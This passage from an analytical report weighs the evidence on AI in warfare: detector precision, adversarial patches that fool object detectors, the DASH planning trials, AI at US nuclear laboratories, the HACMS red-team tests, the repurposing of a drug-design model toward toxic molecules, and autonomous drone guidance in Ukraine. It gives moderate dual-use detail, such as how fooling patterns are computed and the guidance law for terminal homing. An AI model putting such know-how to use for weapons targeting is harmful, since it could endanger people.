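Describing a detector's performance takes at least two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that it flags, and specificity is the share of everything else that it does not flag. A commander looking at an alert also wants to know the detector's precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, 100 of them military, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the military objects and 95% of the others.

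| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts are correct, a precision of 16%, because real targets are rare, as with the hostile radar tracks. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were military, precision would fall below 2%. Along a trench line where half of the objects were military, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Precision measured on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to the same software's precision over a town.

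To reach 90% precision in the original example without missing more targets, the developers would have to raise specificity from 95% to about 99.9%. They could also add a second check. If it were just as accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, about 90 real targets and 25 false ones would pass both, for a precision of 78%. It is hard to keep the errors unrelated, as the 2003 case of two Patriot batteries with the same radar and software showed.

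### Snow, decoys and printed patterns

All these calculations assume that the detector works as well in the field as it did in testing. Michaelis and colleagues tested this assumption in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). They digitally added snow, fog, blur, noise and other damage to standard photo datasets and ran common detectors on them. The detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original performance. A person can usually still see a car through light snow, but the snow changes the pixel patterns that the detectors learned to recognize.

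Military examples show the same pattern. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Project Maven's software about 60%. The software's accuracy fell below 30% in difficult conditions such as snow. In 2021 an Air Force general told Defense One about a program that engineers had trained to find a single missile seen at an angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time. Its users believed the figure was nearer 90%, which made the low accuracy more dangerous.

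An enemy can also deliberately make detection less accurate. Camouflage lowers sensitivity because the system misses more real targets. Decoys lower precision, and a second check removes a smaller share of them than of ordinary false alarms. If the enemy adds 100 dummy tanks to the example above, and they pass both checks as often as real tanks do, the system flags about 90 real targets, 25 ordinary false alarms and 90 decoys, and precision drops from 78% to 44%.

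Simple tricks can fool a detector when its training data do not include them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes one trial in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA engineers trained a robot's detector on Marines walking around it, then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected. The detector missed all eight, including two who somersaulted towards it, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

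Engineers can also compute a pattern that misleads a detector. They keep the trained network's numbers fixed and change the colours of a picture in small steps, each in the direction that most lowers the detector's score for "person" or "tank". Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, made such a pattern against a widely used detector. With the pattern pasted onto people in test photographs, the detector found 26% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise instead, it found 87%, so covering part of the body accounted for little of the drop.

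The attackers in that study had a copy of the detector, which an army might not have. A pattern tuned to one network often works less well on another, and mud, distance or a thermal camera can stop it from working. Developers can also add known patterns to their training data. These results show how far a good test score can fall when someone alters the scene, but detectors have improved since 2019, so the figures are not estimates for weapons in service today.

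Horowitz and Kahn, at the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that a weapon's software should be narrow, with a few well-defined functions. They doubt that large language models would add much to autonomous weapons at present, and note that such general software would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that a weapon works. A narrow detector can still encounter conditions that its testers didn't foresee, but they at least know which function to test.

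### Planning: the DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people with software in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants included battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets. They worked through simulated problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a threat that had just appeared.

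Six company teams and one Air Force team supplied software for the second round. That September, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced about ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing a type of sensor that the weather would have made useless. The Air Force later said that the software's error rate in this round was about the same as people's.

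According to the Air Force, human crews in the third round, which included Canadian and British personnel, took about 19 minutes per problem, and 48% of their solutions were viable and tactically valid. Software worked up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best program's solutions met the same standard.

The speed advantage is too large for most objections to explain away. The accuracy comparison is weaker because it compares the best program with the human crews in general. A fairer comparison would pair the best program with the best crew, or report every program's score. Evaluators also judged the plans on paper, and nobody flew them against an enemy trying to make them fail.

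People still need to check a program's plans when its success rate rises, and speed can make checking harder. If a program offers 100 plans and 97 are sound, an officer with one minute has little chance of finding the three bad ones, particularly if the first 20 all look fine. An experiment on automation bias would plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the crews caught, which would be a better measure of human control than the time saved.

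### Swarm exercises

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide up work, such as searching different streets, without a pilot for each aircraft. In 2021, at the end of DARPA's OFFSET programme, the contractor Raytheon reported that one person had directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones at a mock town in Fort Campbell. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. American soldiers flew a swarm at Fort Bragg in September 2026 during the exercise Scarlet Dragon 26-3. The Council on Foreign Relations published a photograph of the drones preparing for the flight, but it doesn't show how well they performed.

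Organisers like to announce the number of drones per operator, which measures how well the software relieves people of steering. It does not show how many drones found the right target, how many kept working under jamming or how many were shot down.

### Opponents that adapt

In AlphaDogfight, the human pilot, Banger, could learn during the event, unlike Heron's agent. By the fifth fight, Banger had abandoned standard tactics and was drawing the agent down towards the 1,000-foot floor, where Heron's earlier versions had crashed in nearly half of their defensive fights. This fight lasted longer than the previous ones, but Heron had fixed that weakness and the agent won again. Those few minutes were the only part of the contest that resembled a war in which each side studies the other.

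Researchers have tested the same idea at greater length in the game of Go. KataGo, a program that learned largely by self-play, beats the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to find KataGo's mistakes. It won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into positions that self-play had rarely produced. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and also won. The researchers later tried three defences, including training on the attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

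Air combat differs from Go in ways that help the defender. The attacking program played KataGo a vast number of times, while a pilot who misjudges an AI-flown jet may not get a second try. An enemy could get more practice by recovering crashed drones and running their software in a simulator. Defenders can also update their software, and the X-62A's engineers sometimes did so while the jet was in the air. Ben Bradley, a retired F-16 pilot, repeated the pilots' saying that "the enemy gets a vote" in an article promoting Shield AI's Hivemind software after it flew the YFQ-44A (Bradley, 2026).

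Every aircraft with the same network has the same blind spots, whereas a human pilot can reason about something new, and other pilots in the squadron may respond to it differently. Advocates of faster development can fairly reply that human pilots also train against known opponents, and that armies have never waited for a perfect test. Still, a more informative trial would let an opposing team study the system between rounds, let the developers retrain it, and report how its success rate changed from one round to the next.

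## Laboratory evidence on AI in the design of weapons

Engineers also use machine learning when choosing a weapon's shape and materials. They have traditionally made these choices using calculations, simulations and physical tests. A trained model can replace much of the calculation, so the time it saves depends on how much of the work was calculation.

### Simulate, approximate, search, test

Engineers predict how hot a missile's nose will get with a program that divides the air around it into millions of small cells and solves the equations of fluid flow in each one. At hypersonic speeds, more than five times the speed of sound, one run can take a supercomputer most of a day. Engineers therefore run the simulation for only a few dozen designs and train a neural network on the results. The network, called a surrogate model, gives approximate answers in a fraction of a second. A search program,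 called an optimiser, then uses the surrogate to evaluate hundreds or thousands of candidate designs. Engineers rerun the full simulation on the most promising ones, and build and test the few that still look good.

Shukla, Redding and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates*, give unusually complete figures for the computer part of this loop. The team, which included a scientist from the US Army Research Laboratory, studied a waverider, a craft that gets lift from its own shock wave. They simulated it at 29 angles to the airflow, and each simulation took 20 hours on 1,024 processor cores. Their surrogate predicts the heating *q* at each point *x* on the surface, for a given angle α, as a sum of patterns:

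*q*(*x*; α) = *b*₁(α) φ₁(*x*) + *b*₂(α) φ₂(*x*) + … + *b*ᵣ(α) φᵣ(*x*)

Each φ is a fixed pattern of heating over the surface, and each *b* is the amount of that pattern present at angle α. One network learns the patterns and another learns the amounts.

The team tested the surrogate on seven angles, each time leaving one out, retraining the networks and predicting the missing result. The predictions were off by at most 0.22% for total heat load and 0.61% for peak heating. The surrogate then calculated results for 561 angles in 220 seconds on a single processor. Simulating all of them would have taken the 1,024 cores about 15 months.

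That comparison leaves out the 29 simulations needed for training, which took about 24 days of supercomputer time. Counting them, the surrogate reduced the amount of simulation needed by a factor of about 19. The problem was also easy, because only the angle changed and the total heat load varied smoothly with it. An engineer could have estimated that total fairly well by drawing a curve through the 29 results. Surrogates are more valuable when many features of a design change at once, but they then need more simulations for training.

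The optimiser discards any option if another is better on one goal and at least as good on the rest. The remaining options form a Pareto front, and choosing among them means deciding how much drag or heat to accept for more lift. Shukla and colleagues gave the three goals equal weight, but their recommendations still differed by 8 degrees depending on which standard formula they used to combine the goals.

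They also trained a surrogate on a family of blunt nose shapes, and it evaluated 1,001 candidates in about three minutes. Its error was 1.16% for drag and 5.29% for peak heating. The 200 shortlisted designs differed in peak heating by only 4.42%, less than the surrogate's error, so it could not reliably rank them on that measure.

Searching many designs makes this problem worse, because the optimiser tends to pick designs that the surrogate overrates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the surrogate's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1%. The top-ranked design will typically appear about 3% better than average, entirely because of error. Engineers can catch such errors by running the full simulation on the top-ranked designs, and can then add the results to the surrogate's training data.

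Shukla and colleagues measured their errors against simulations, not wind-tunnel or flight tests, but simulations can be wrong too, and only a physical test will reveal that. Their nose shapes represent wear from extreme heat, but the simulations do not calculate how the material burns away. *Learning 3D Hypersonic Flow with Physics-Enhanced Neural Fields* (2026) reports that a surrogate model for NASA's Orion re-entry capsule predicts in seconds airflow that takes hundreds of hours to simulate. The paper recommends using such models for early exploration, followed by selected simulations and eventually experiments.

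### The nuclear weapons laboratories

American nuclear weapons designers cannot finish this loop with a full-scale test, because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory relies instead on computer models and smaller experiments. It also has records from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests.

In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3, a large language model trained to reason through problems in steps, was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Staff at the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Los Alamos said they would use it for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, described AI's uses there as analysing diagnostic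 data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities. In 2026, a year into the partnership, Los Alamos reported that use of the models had grown.

Keating (2026), in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, interviewed the people who run the system. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director of high-performance computing, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". Grider said staff can give a simulated weapon a particular defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways". Those simulations run on physics software of a kind the laboratories have used for decades, so they don't show what the language model adds. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped AI could help find an explosive that is safer to drop and handle, and make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. Lang also thought it was a mistake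 to describe AI development as an arms race.

The laboratories publish more about fusion experiments than about warheads. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel until it fuses, and physicists use the results to maintain the nuclear stockpile and in energy research. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025), by a team from all three weapons laboratories, describes language-model agents for designing fusion experiments. A designer types a request in ordinary language and the agents turn it into the input files for a physics simulation, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*. In summer 2025, Livermore planned to devote El Capitan, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, to an automated search for better fusion designs, according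 to *Robust optimization of the ICF design on El Capitan*.

Plans for warheads are more ambitious. The Genesis Mission, a U.S. federal programme launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, included seven nuclear and national security projects among its first 26 challenges, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One project, described in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, would connect surrogate models, AI agents and computer models of factories so that designers and manufacturers can revise a weapon together. The department promises "a revolution in weapons design and production" and new weapons in a fraction of the usual time. Another project would turn eight decades of paper reports, drawings and photographs into data for simulations.

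These are goals in a document written to justify spending. Growing use of o3 is better evidence, since busy scientists would probably abandon a useless tool, but it does not show how much time it saves them on weapons work. A useful study would give similar design problems to teams with and without the model and check their answers against experiments, but the laboratories do not appear to have published one.

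Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, argues in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that the laboratory's combination of classified data, experimental facilities and computing power calls for close public attention. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised selective review of nuclear security uses and advice from its researchers with security clearances. The public cannot check how the review or the advice works on a classified network. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Scientific American that AI in weapons work is "just another way of doing computers". He was more worried about people treating its answers as truth, particularly when assessing a possible nuclear attack.

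China's weapons institutes publish little about warheads, but some of their open research uses methods similar to those at Los Alamos. In 2020 a Chinese and American team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for using a neural network to simulate more than 100 million atoms with nearly the accuracy of quantum-mechanical calculations. One of its lead researchers worked at Beijing's Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which belongs to China's nuclear weapons developer. The team ran the simulation on Summit, a US Department of Energy supercomputer. Los Alamos has used machine-learning models of the same general kind to study many materials.

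The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that a team at the China Ship Design and Research Centre had used AI to lay out a warship's electrical systems in a day, a job that the team said would take human designers nearly a year. Electrical layout is only one part of designing a warship, and a shipyard still has to build the ship. These publications show that Chinese researchers have comparable methods, but they are poor evidence of which country designs weapons faster, because both governments keep the most relevant work secret.

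### Proving that control software is correct

Weapons designers use symbolic methods mainly to verify software that must not fail. Ordinary testing runs a program on selected inputs. In formal verification, engineers write a specification in precise logic, such as "no message from the camera computer can change the flight controls", and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

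DARPA tried to secure aircraft software against intruders in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, researchers started with a hobbyist's quadcopter. They used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, and divided the software into partitions so that an intruder in one could not reach the others. A red team of hired attackers then failed to break in.

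The researchers moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a crew. The red team soon took over its flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was safe from cyberattack. After the researchers rebuilt the software, the red team spent six weeks trying to get in again and failed, even though it had the design documents and source code. The researchers then gave the red team access to the partition that ran the camera, but it could not get out of that partition. In a final test, the red team attacked from inside the partition while the helicopter was flying with two pilots on board. The attack failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

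HACMS is stronger evidence than most weapons demonstrations because the same kind of attack succeeded before the change and failed after it, even though the attackers knew the system well. But its proofs, like BehaVerify's proofs about drone controllers, cover only what engineers specified. They can show that a hacked camera cannot steer the helicopter, but not that a neural network has correctly identified a tank in the camera's image.

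The labor required has limited the method. The HACMS helicopter used seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart. The original proof that seL4 was correct took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Language models could greatly reduce this labor, since they now write long mathematical proofs that pass a proof checker. The checker applies the same test whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so engineers can let a model try thousands of times and keep a proof that passes. People still have to make sure that the specification covers what matters.

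In an expanded edition of its Genesis list, the U.S. Department of Energy proposes using AI agents to direct mathematical analysis tools across old and third-party software whose behaviour nobody can currently verify. The department cites experts who estimate that building such a capability by hand would take decades, and predicts that AI will cut the time to years. The Pentagon's contribution includes an exploratory project on neuro-symbolic agents. Proofs about old software are harder than those in HACMS, where researchers could rewrite most of the code to make the proofs possible.

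### From a predicted molecule to a weapon

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company showed how AI used to design medicines could also help design chemical weapons. Their model proposed new medicines and steered away from toxic molecules. For a conference on the security risks of new science, they changed the model to seek toxicity instead, and within hours it had produced a long list of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers did not make any of these molecules.

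The experiment showed that people with ordinary drug-discovery tools could easily redirect them to design toxic molecules, but it did not produce a weapon. A toxicity score is an estimate, and it can be badly wrong for molecules unlike those in the training data. Someone would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, keep it stable and spread it effectively. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose attacks killed people in the 1990s, had serious trouble with production and delivery despite having trained chemists and plenty of money. These steps would be much easier for a state with its own chemical laboratories than for a small group, so a list of predicted molecules could be more useful to a state.

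Researchers later tested whether language models help people who lack such training. In a RAND Corporation exercise published in 2024, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The exercise did not test the practical skills that laboratory work requires.

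Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that skill directly. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

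This result is a useful correction to those from written tests, on which leading models had already outperformed experts in biology. But it does not show that AI help is worthless, because fewer than ten people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Participants also used models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. The trial is even weaker evidence about trained scientists, who have the hands-on skills that novices lack and might gain more from a model's suggestions.

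### How much development time AI can save

Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, and design calculations take two of those years. If AI makes the calculations 100 times faster, the project still takes just over eight years. To save more time, AI would also have to speed up testing, approval and production, or make some of that work unnecessary.

The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledges most of these obstacles. It lists scarce experimental facilities, heavy paperwork, scattered data and dependence on many sites as causes of delay in nuclear weapons work. Its proposed AI tools would plan experiments so that each one yields more information, and check early whether factories can make a design. It says that weapons professionals will remain responsible for the most consequential technical judgements. Advocates of faster development can reasonably argue that savings at every stage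 would add up to much more than the savings from faster calculation alone. So far the department has published targets for most of these savings, but few measurements.

An improved fusion target design produced 5 megajoules of energy in one test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a record 8.6 megajoules when physicists tried it again in April 2025. The laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026) attributes the gain to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. A surrogate model that assumes a perfect target would miss the effect of better manufacturing, but one given data on real flaws might help engineers decide which flaws are worth removing.

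Warheads take even longer to develop. In October 2024 the NNSA completed the first plutonium core for the W87-1, a new warhead for land-based missiles. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science & Technology on a Mission* (2026) gives fiscal year 2033 as the planned date for the first complete production unit. The laboratories began the W87-1 before they had today's language models, so its schedule is not a fair test of those models. But it shows that years of qualifying parts, building equipment and handling plutonium safely can remain after a major component exists.

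Small drones have fewer of these constraints. Factories can change a cheap airframe in weeks, and developers can retrain the drone's software in wartime without changing the factory.

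## Field evidence from Ukraine: drones that guide themselves to a target

Ukraine and Russia revise drone software in this way while they fight. Much of this software goes into first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed and crashes into the target. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, estimates that drones caused less than 10% of frontline casualties in 2022 and more than 70% in 2025. An FPV pilot needs a radio link to the drone, which a jammer can break by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Both armies have responded with software that finishes the attack after the link fails.

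### From a marked target to a strike

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, CSIS, 2025) describes how pilots use the VGI-9, a common Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot flies the drone towards the front by hand. If jamming disrupts the signal, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. When the pilot sees a target, they lock on to it, and the onboard computer flies the drone the rest of the way. If the link still works, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly.

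The simplest trackers contain no trained model, so some drones that soldiers and salespeople call "AI drones" use no machine learning. The software saves the small patch of pixels around the marked point and looks for the best match in the next frame. It takes that match as the target's new position, saves a fresh patch and repeats this many times a second. Kostiuk and colleagues say that basic systems track contrast and need no training, and they put the VGI-9 closer to this kind. More advanced systems use a neural network to recognise the type of object, which helps them keep tracking a truck when it passes behind a tree.

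The computer then has to steer. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the drone and the target will collide. A standard rule in missile guidance, called proportional navigation, keeps the direction constant by turning in proportion to any change:

*a* = *N* × *v* × *ω*

Here *a* is the sideways acceleration, *v* is the speed at which the two are closing, *ω* is how fast the direction to the target is rotating, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5.

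The software has to guide the drone without the operator for only a short time. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to Bondar, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour crosses 300 metres in 11 seconds. Guidance also helps when nobody is jamming. Bondar reports signal delays of two to three seconds, and a truck moving at 60 kilometres per hour travels 33 metres in two seconds.

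A press account, *Ukranian Drones*, describes one such attack in 2025. A Ukrainian pilot released a Bumblebee, an American-made drone, towards a building that Russian soldiers were using. The link failed during the descent, but the drone kept adjusting its course and exploded against an outer wall. Human-piloted drones had missed the same building. Nobody could tell whether the explosion hurt any soldiers.

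Other software finds targets for the pilot. A Ukrainian kit called ZIR recognises tanks, artillery, infantry, and civilian cars and minivans from about a kilometre away. Its maker told Bondar that operators could also upload a mission for the drone to find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon, although the same kit provides only terminal guidance when a pilot marks the target.

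### Finding the way without satellites

Both armies also jam satellite navigation, and a camera can partly replace it. In visual odometry, software follows features on the ground from frame to frame and calculates how far the drone has moved. Small errors accumulate, so a drone that misjudges distance by 1% will be a kilometre off after 100 kilometres. The computer therefore compares the view below with stored satellite images and corrects its estimate of the drone's position when it finds a match. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation of Russian long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used image matching in the 1980s. Image matching can now run on a computer cheap enough to lose on every flight.

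Bondar describes a 2024 demonstration in which Ukrainian forces flew Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance drone 95 kilometres into contested territory, using the company's Hivemind software to estimate the drone's position without satellites. The drone found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back coordinates for a successful rocket strike. Hitting a specific part of a building is harder than finding the right area. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone could fly parts of its route by itself, but its operators still steered most of the final approach by hand.

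### How much guidance improves hit rates

The most widely quoted figures on AI guidance come from Bondar, who interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They said that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

If each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, the expected number of drones per hit is 1/*p*. That gives 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. Eight or nine drones per hit would mean a success rate of 11% to 13%, near the bottom of the range the interviewees gave. The two claims are therefore consistent, but this is weak confirmation because they came from the same group of people.

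The size of the improvement depends on the pilot. Frontline operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10% to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30% to 50%. For a pilot who already hits 40% of the time, a rise to 75% would not double the success rate. The software mainly makes up for a lack of skill, and it cuts training to half an hour to a day. That could matter more to Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, than improving its best pilots.

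The hit rate also depends on which missions it includes. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% of the team's sorties hit their target. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when Jajcay included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or jamming.

Bondar's figures are estimates by officials and manufacturers, not results from a published trial. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them, but manufacturers profit from high numbers, and units may save guided drones for easier targets, such as vehicles in the open. An army could test the claim by switching the guidance on for a randomly chosen half of its flights and counting hits in both groups. It would have to count destroyed targets separately, since the VGI-9 can usually hit a tank but cannot reliably hit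 its weakest point.

Armies' purchases of the software do not prove the 75% figure either. Suppose an unguided drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $100, the top of the price range that one Ukrainian maker, The Fourth Law, gave Bondar. At a 15% success rate, each hit costs about $3,300 in unguided drones. The module would pay for itself if it raised the rate to 18%.

Bondar also found that fog, rain, snow and dense city streets often interfere with the recognition software. Soldiers are even more wary of software that coordinates several drones. Ukrainian units that use such software from the company Swarmer typically fly three to eight drones at a time. Kostiuk and colleagues found that frontline personnel were cautious about going further because communications are unreliable, the drones cost more and combat conditions change quickly.

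### From small batches to mass use

*The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare* (2023) describes an early test in a Ukrainian field in which jamming cut a drone's link to its operator, but the drone still destroyed the target the operator had already chosen. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 report for the Institute for the Study of War, described a race between Russia and Ukraine to develop drones that guide themselves to a target (Stepanenko, 2025). Neither side was yet using them at scale, according to a summary of the report in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. In the attack on the Russian aircraft, AI was a backup for drones that lost their signal.

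That assessment is now out of date. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that AI targeting spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached much longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. From spring 2026, Ukraine used these fixed-wing drones to attack Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front.

One of these drones is the Hornet, a loitering munition that can circle in search of a target before diving on it. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives its range as more than 200 kilometres. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes had used AI guidance and targeting. That total, about 110 a day, comes from one unnamed source and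 covers all the Hornets used, whether or not they hit anything. A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass agreed that Ukraine was using autonomously guided drones, but said that most followed pre-programmed routes and that people still controlled some of those sent against valuable targets.

Ground robots are further behind because shellfire keeps changing the terrain their software has to interpret. A Ukrainian brigade tried AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).

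Mass use does not show that AI is changing the course of the war. RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* quotes an analyst who attributes Ukraine's better performance partly to drones, but much more to improved coordination between drones, infantry and artillery.

### Fibre-optic drones

A drone can also resist jamming without AI, by unreeling a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Jammers cannot affect the cable, and the drone gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine experimented with the idea from 2022 but struggled to produce the drones in quantity, and that Russia increased its production rapidly from November 2024. Russian fibre-optic drones usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports say 65. The cable makes them heavier, slower and harder to control.

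These drones weaken the argument that jamming forces armies to let software control the last seconds of an attack, since a person can steer them until impact at short range. Supporters of AI guidance can reply that a Hornet flies farther than any cable reaches, and that a cable doesn't make an unskilled pilot more accurate.

### Russian systems

Russia builds its guided drones from similar parts. In July 2026 Ukrainians examined the wreck of a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, and found a camera and a computer but no control antenna, according to *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026). In August investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in another Russian drone. German-made Vector reconnaissance drones in Ukrainian service carry computers from the same family.

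Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian guidance systems can run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer popular with hobbyists, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Ukrainian military intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in a version of the jet-powered Geran-5, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

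Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN trace part of the work to a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, who in 2022 discussed drone cameras and navigation without satellites. The researcher's name later appeared on patents for recognising military vehicles and guiding aircraft. Russia now uses drones and missiles that can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and continue after losing their operator's signal, which are the same functions that Ukrainian companies sell.

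Russia has also improved weapons without AI. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite jamming, and that researchers attribute this to better satellite navigation. Better accuracy under jamming therefore doesn't by itself show that a weapon uses AI.

### Whether any drone selects its own targets

As with the Altius, looking at a drone may not reveal whether a person or software chose its target. Bondar found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield in early 2025, and in February 2026 Kostiuk and colleagues concluded that people still controlled lethal decisions. Later reports suggest that this has changed.

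The Molniya's missing antenna suggests that nobody steered the drone at the end of its flight, but it is weak evidence that the drone chose its own target. An officer could have loaded the coordinates or a picture of the target before launch.

The drone that investigators examined in August is a stronger case. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the drone's object-recognition software was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the code that specified what to look for. Such software would let a drone search for a target instead of flying to a fixed point. But the investigators work for one side in the war. Outsiders would need the code, the mission settings and any recorded video to confirm the finding. This evidence could show whether somebody had picked the target in advance.

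Much of the other public evidence comes from one man, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises the Ukrainian government. Litnarovych relied on him for the detail about the Molniya's missing antenna. Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, relied on him for a report that Russia was using the new version in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* cites him for the claim that Russian drones identify and strike targets without an operator, and adds that they do not distinguish civilian targets from military ones. The Russian outlet Lenta.ru was also repeating Beskrestnov's words in *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026), so its article is not a Russian admission. Beskrestnov has unusual access to wreckage and may well be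 right, but these articles all rely on him and so do not corroborate one another.

On 2 December 2026 Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones in a daytime attack that killed ten people in Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). Kryzhanivska reports that the drones used autonomous guidance. According to a Ukrainian summary, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, Beskrestnov told the Financial Times that when jamming disrupts such a drone, its standard program keeps it searching for a target until the fuel runs out, while another setting makes it strike wherever it is. A drone that keeps searching is selecting targets in the sense of the Pentagon's directive. A drone on the other setting has no target, but may be just as dangerous over a city.

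Janes's reference guide describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Rozouvan's source said that most strikes used AI targeting, but that does not establish whether an operator approved each target.

On this evidence, Russia has probably used drones that select their own targets, and Ukraine probably has drones that can do so. How often either army uses them that way is unknown. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

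### The Libya claim

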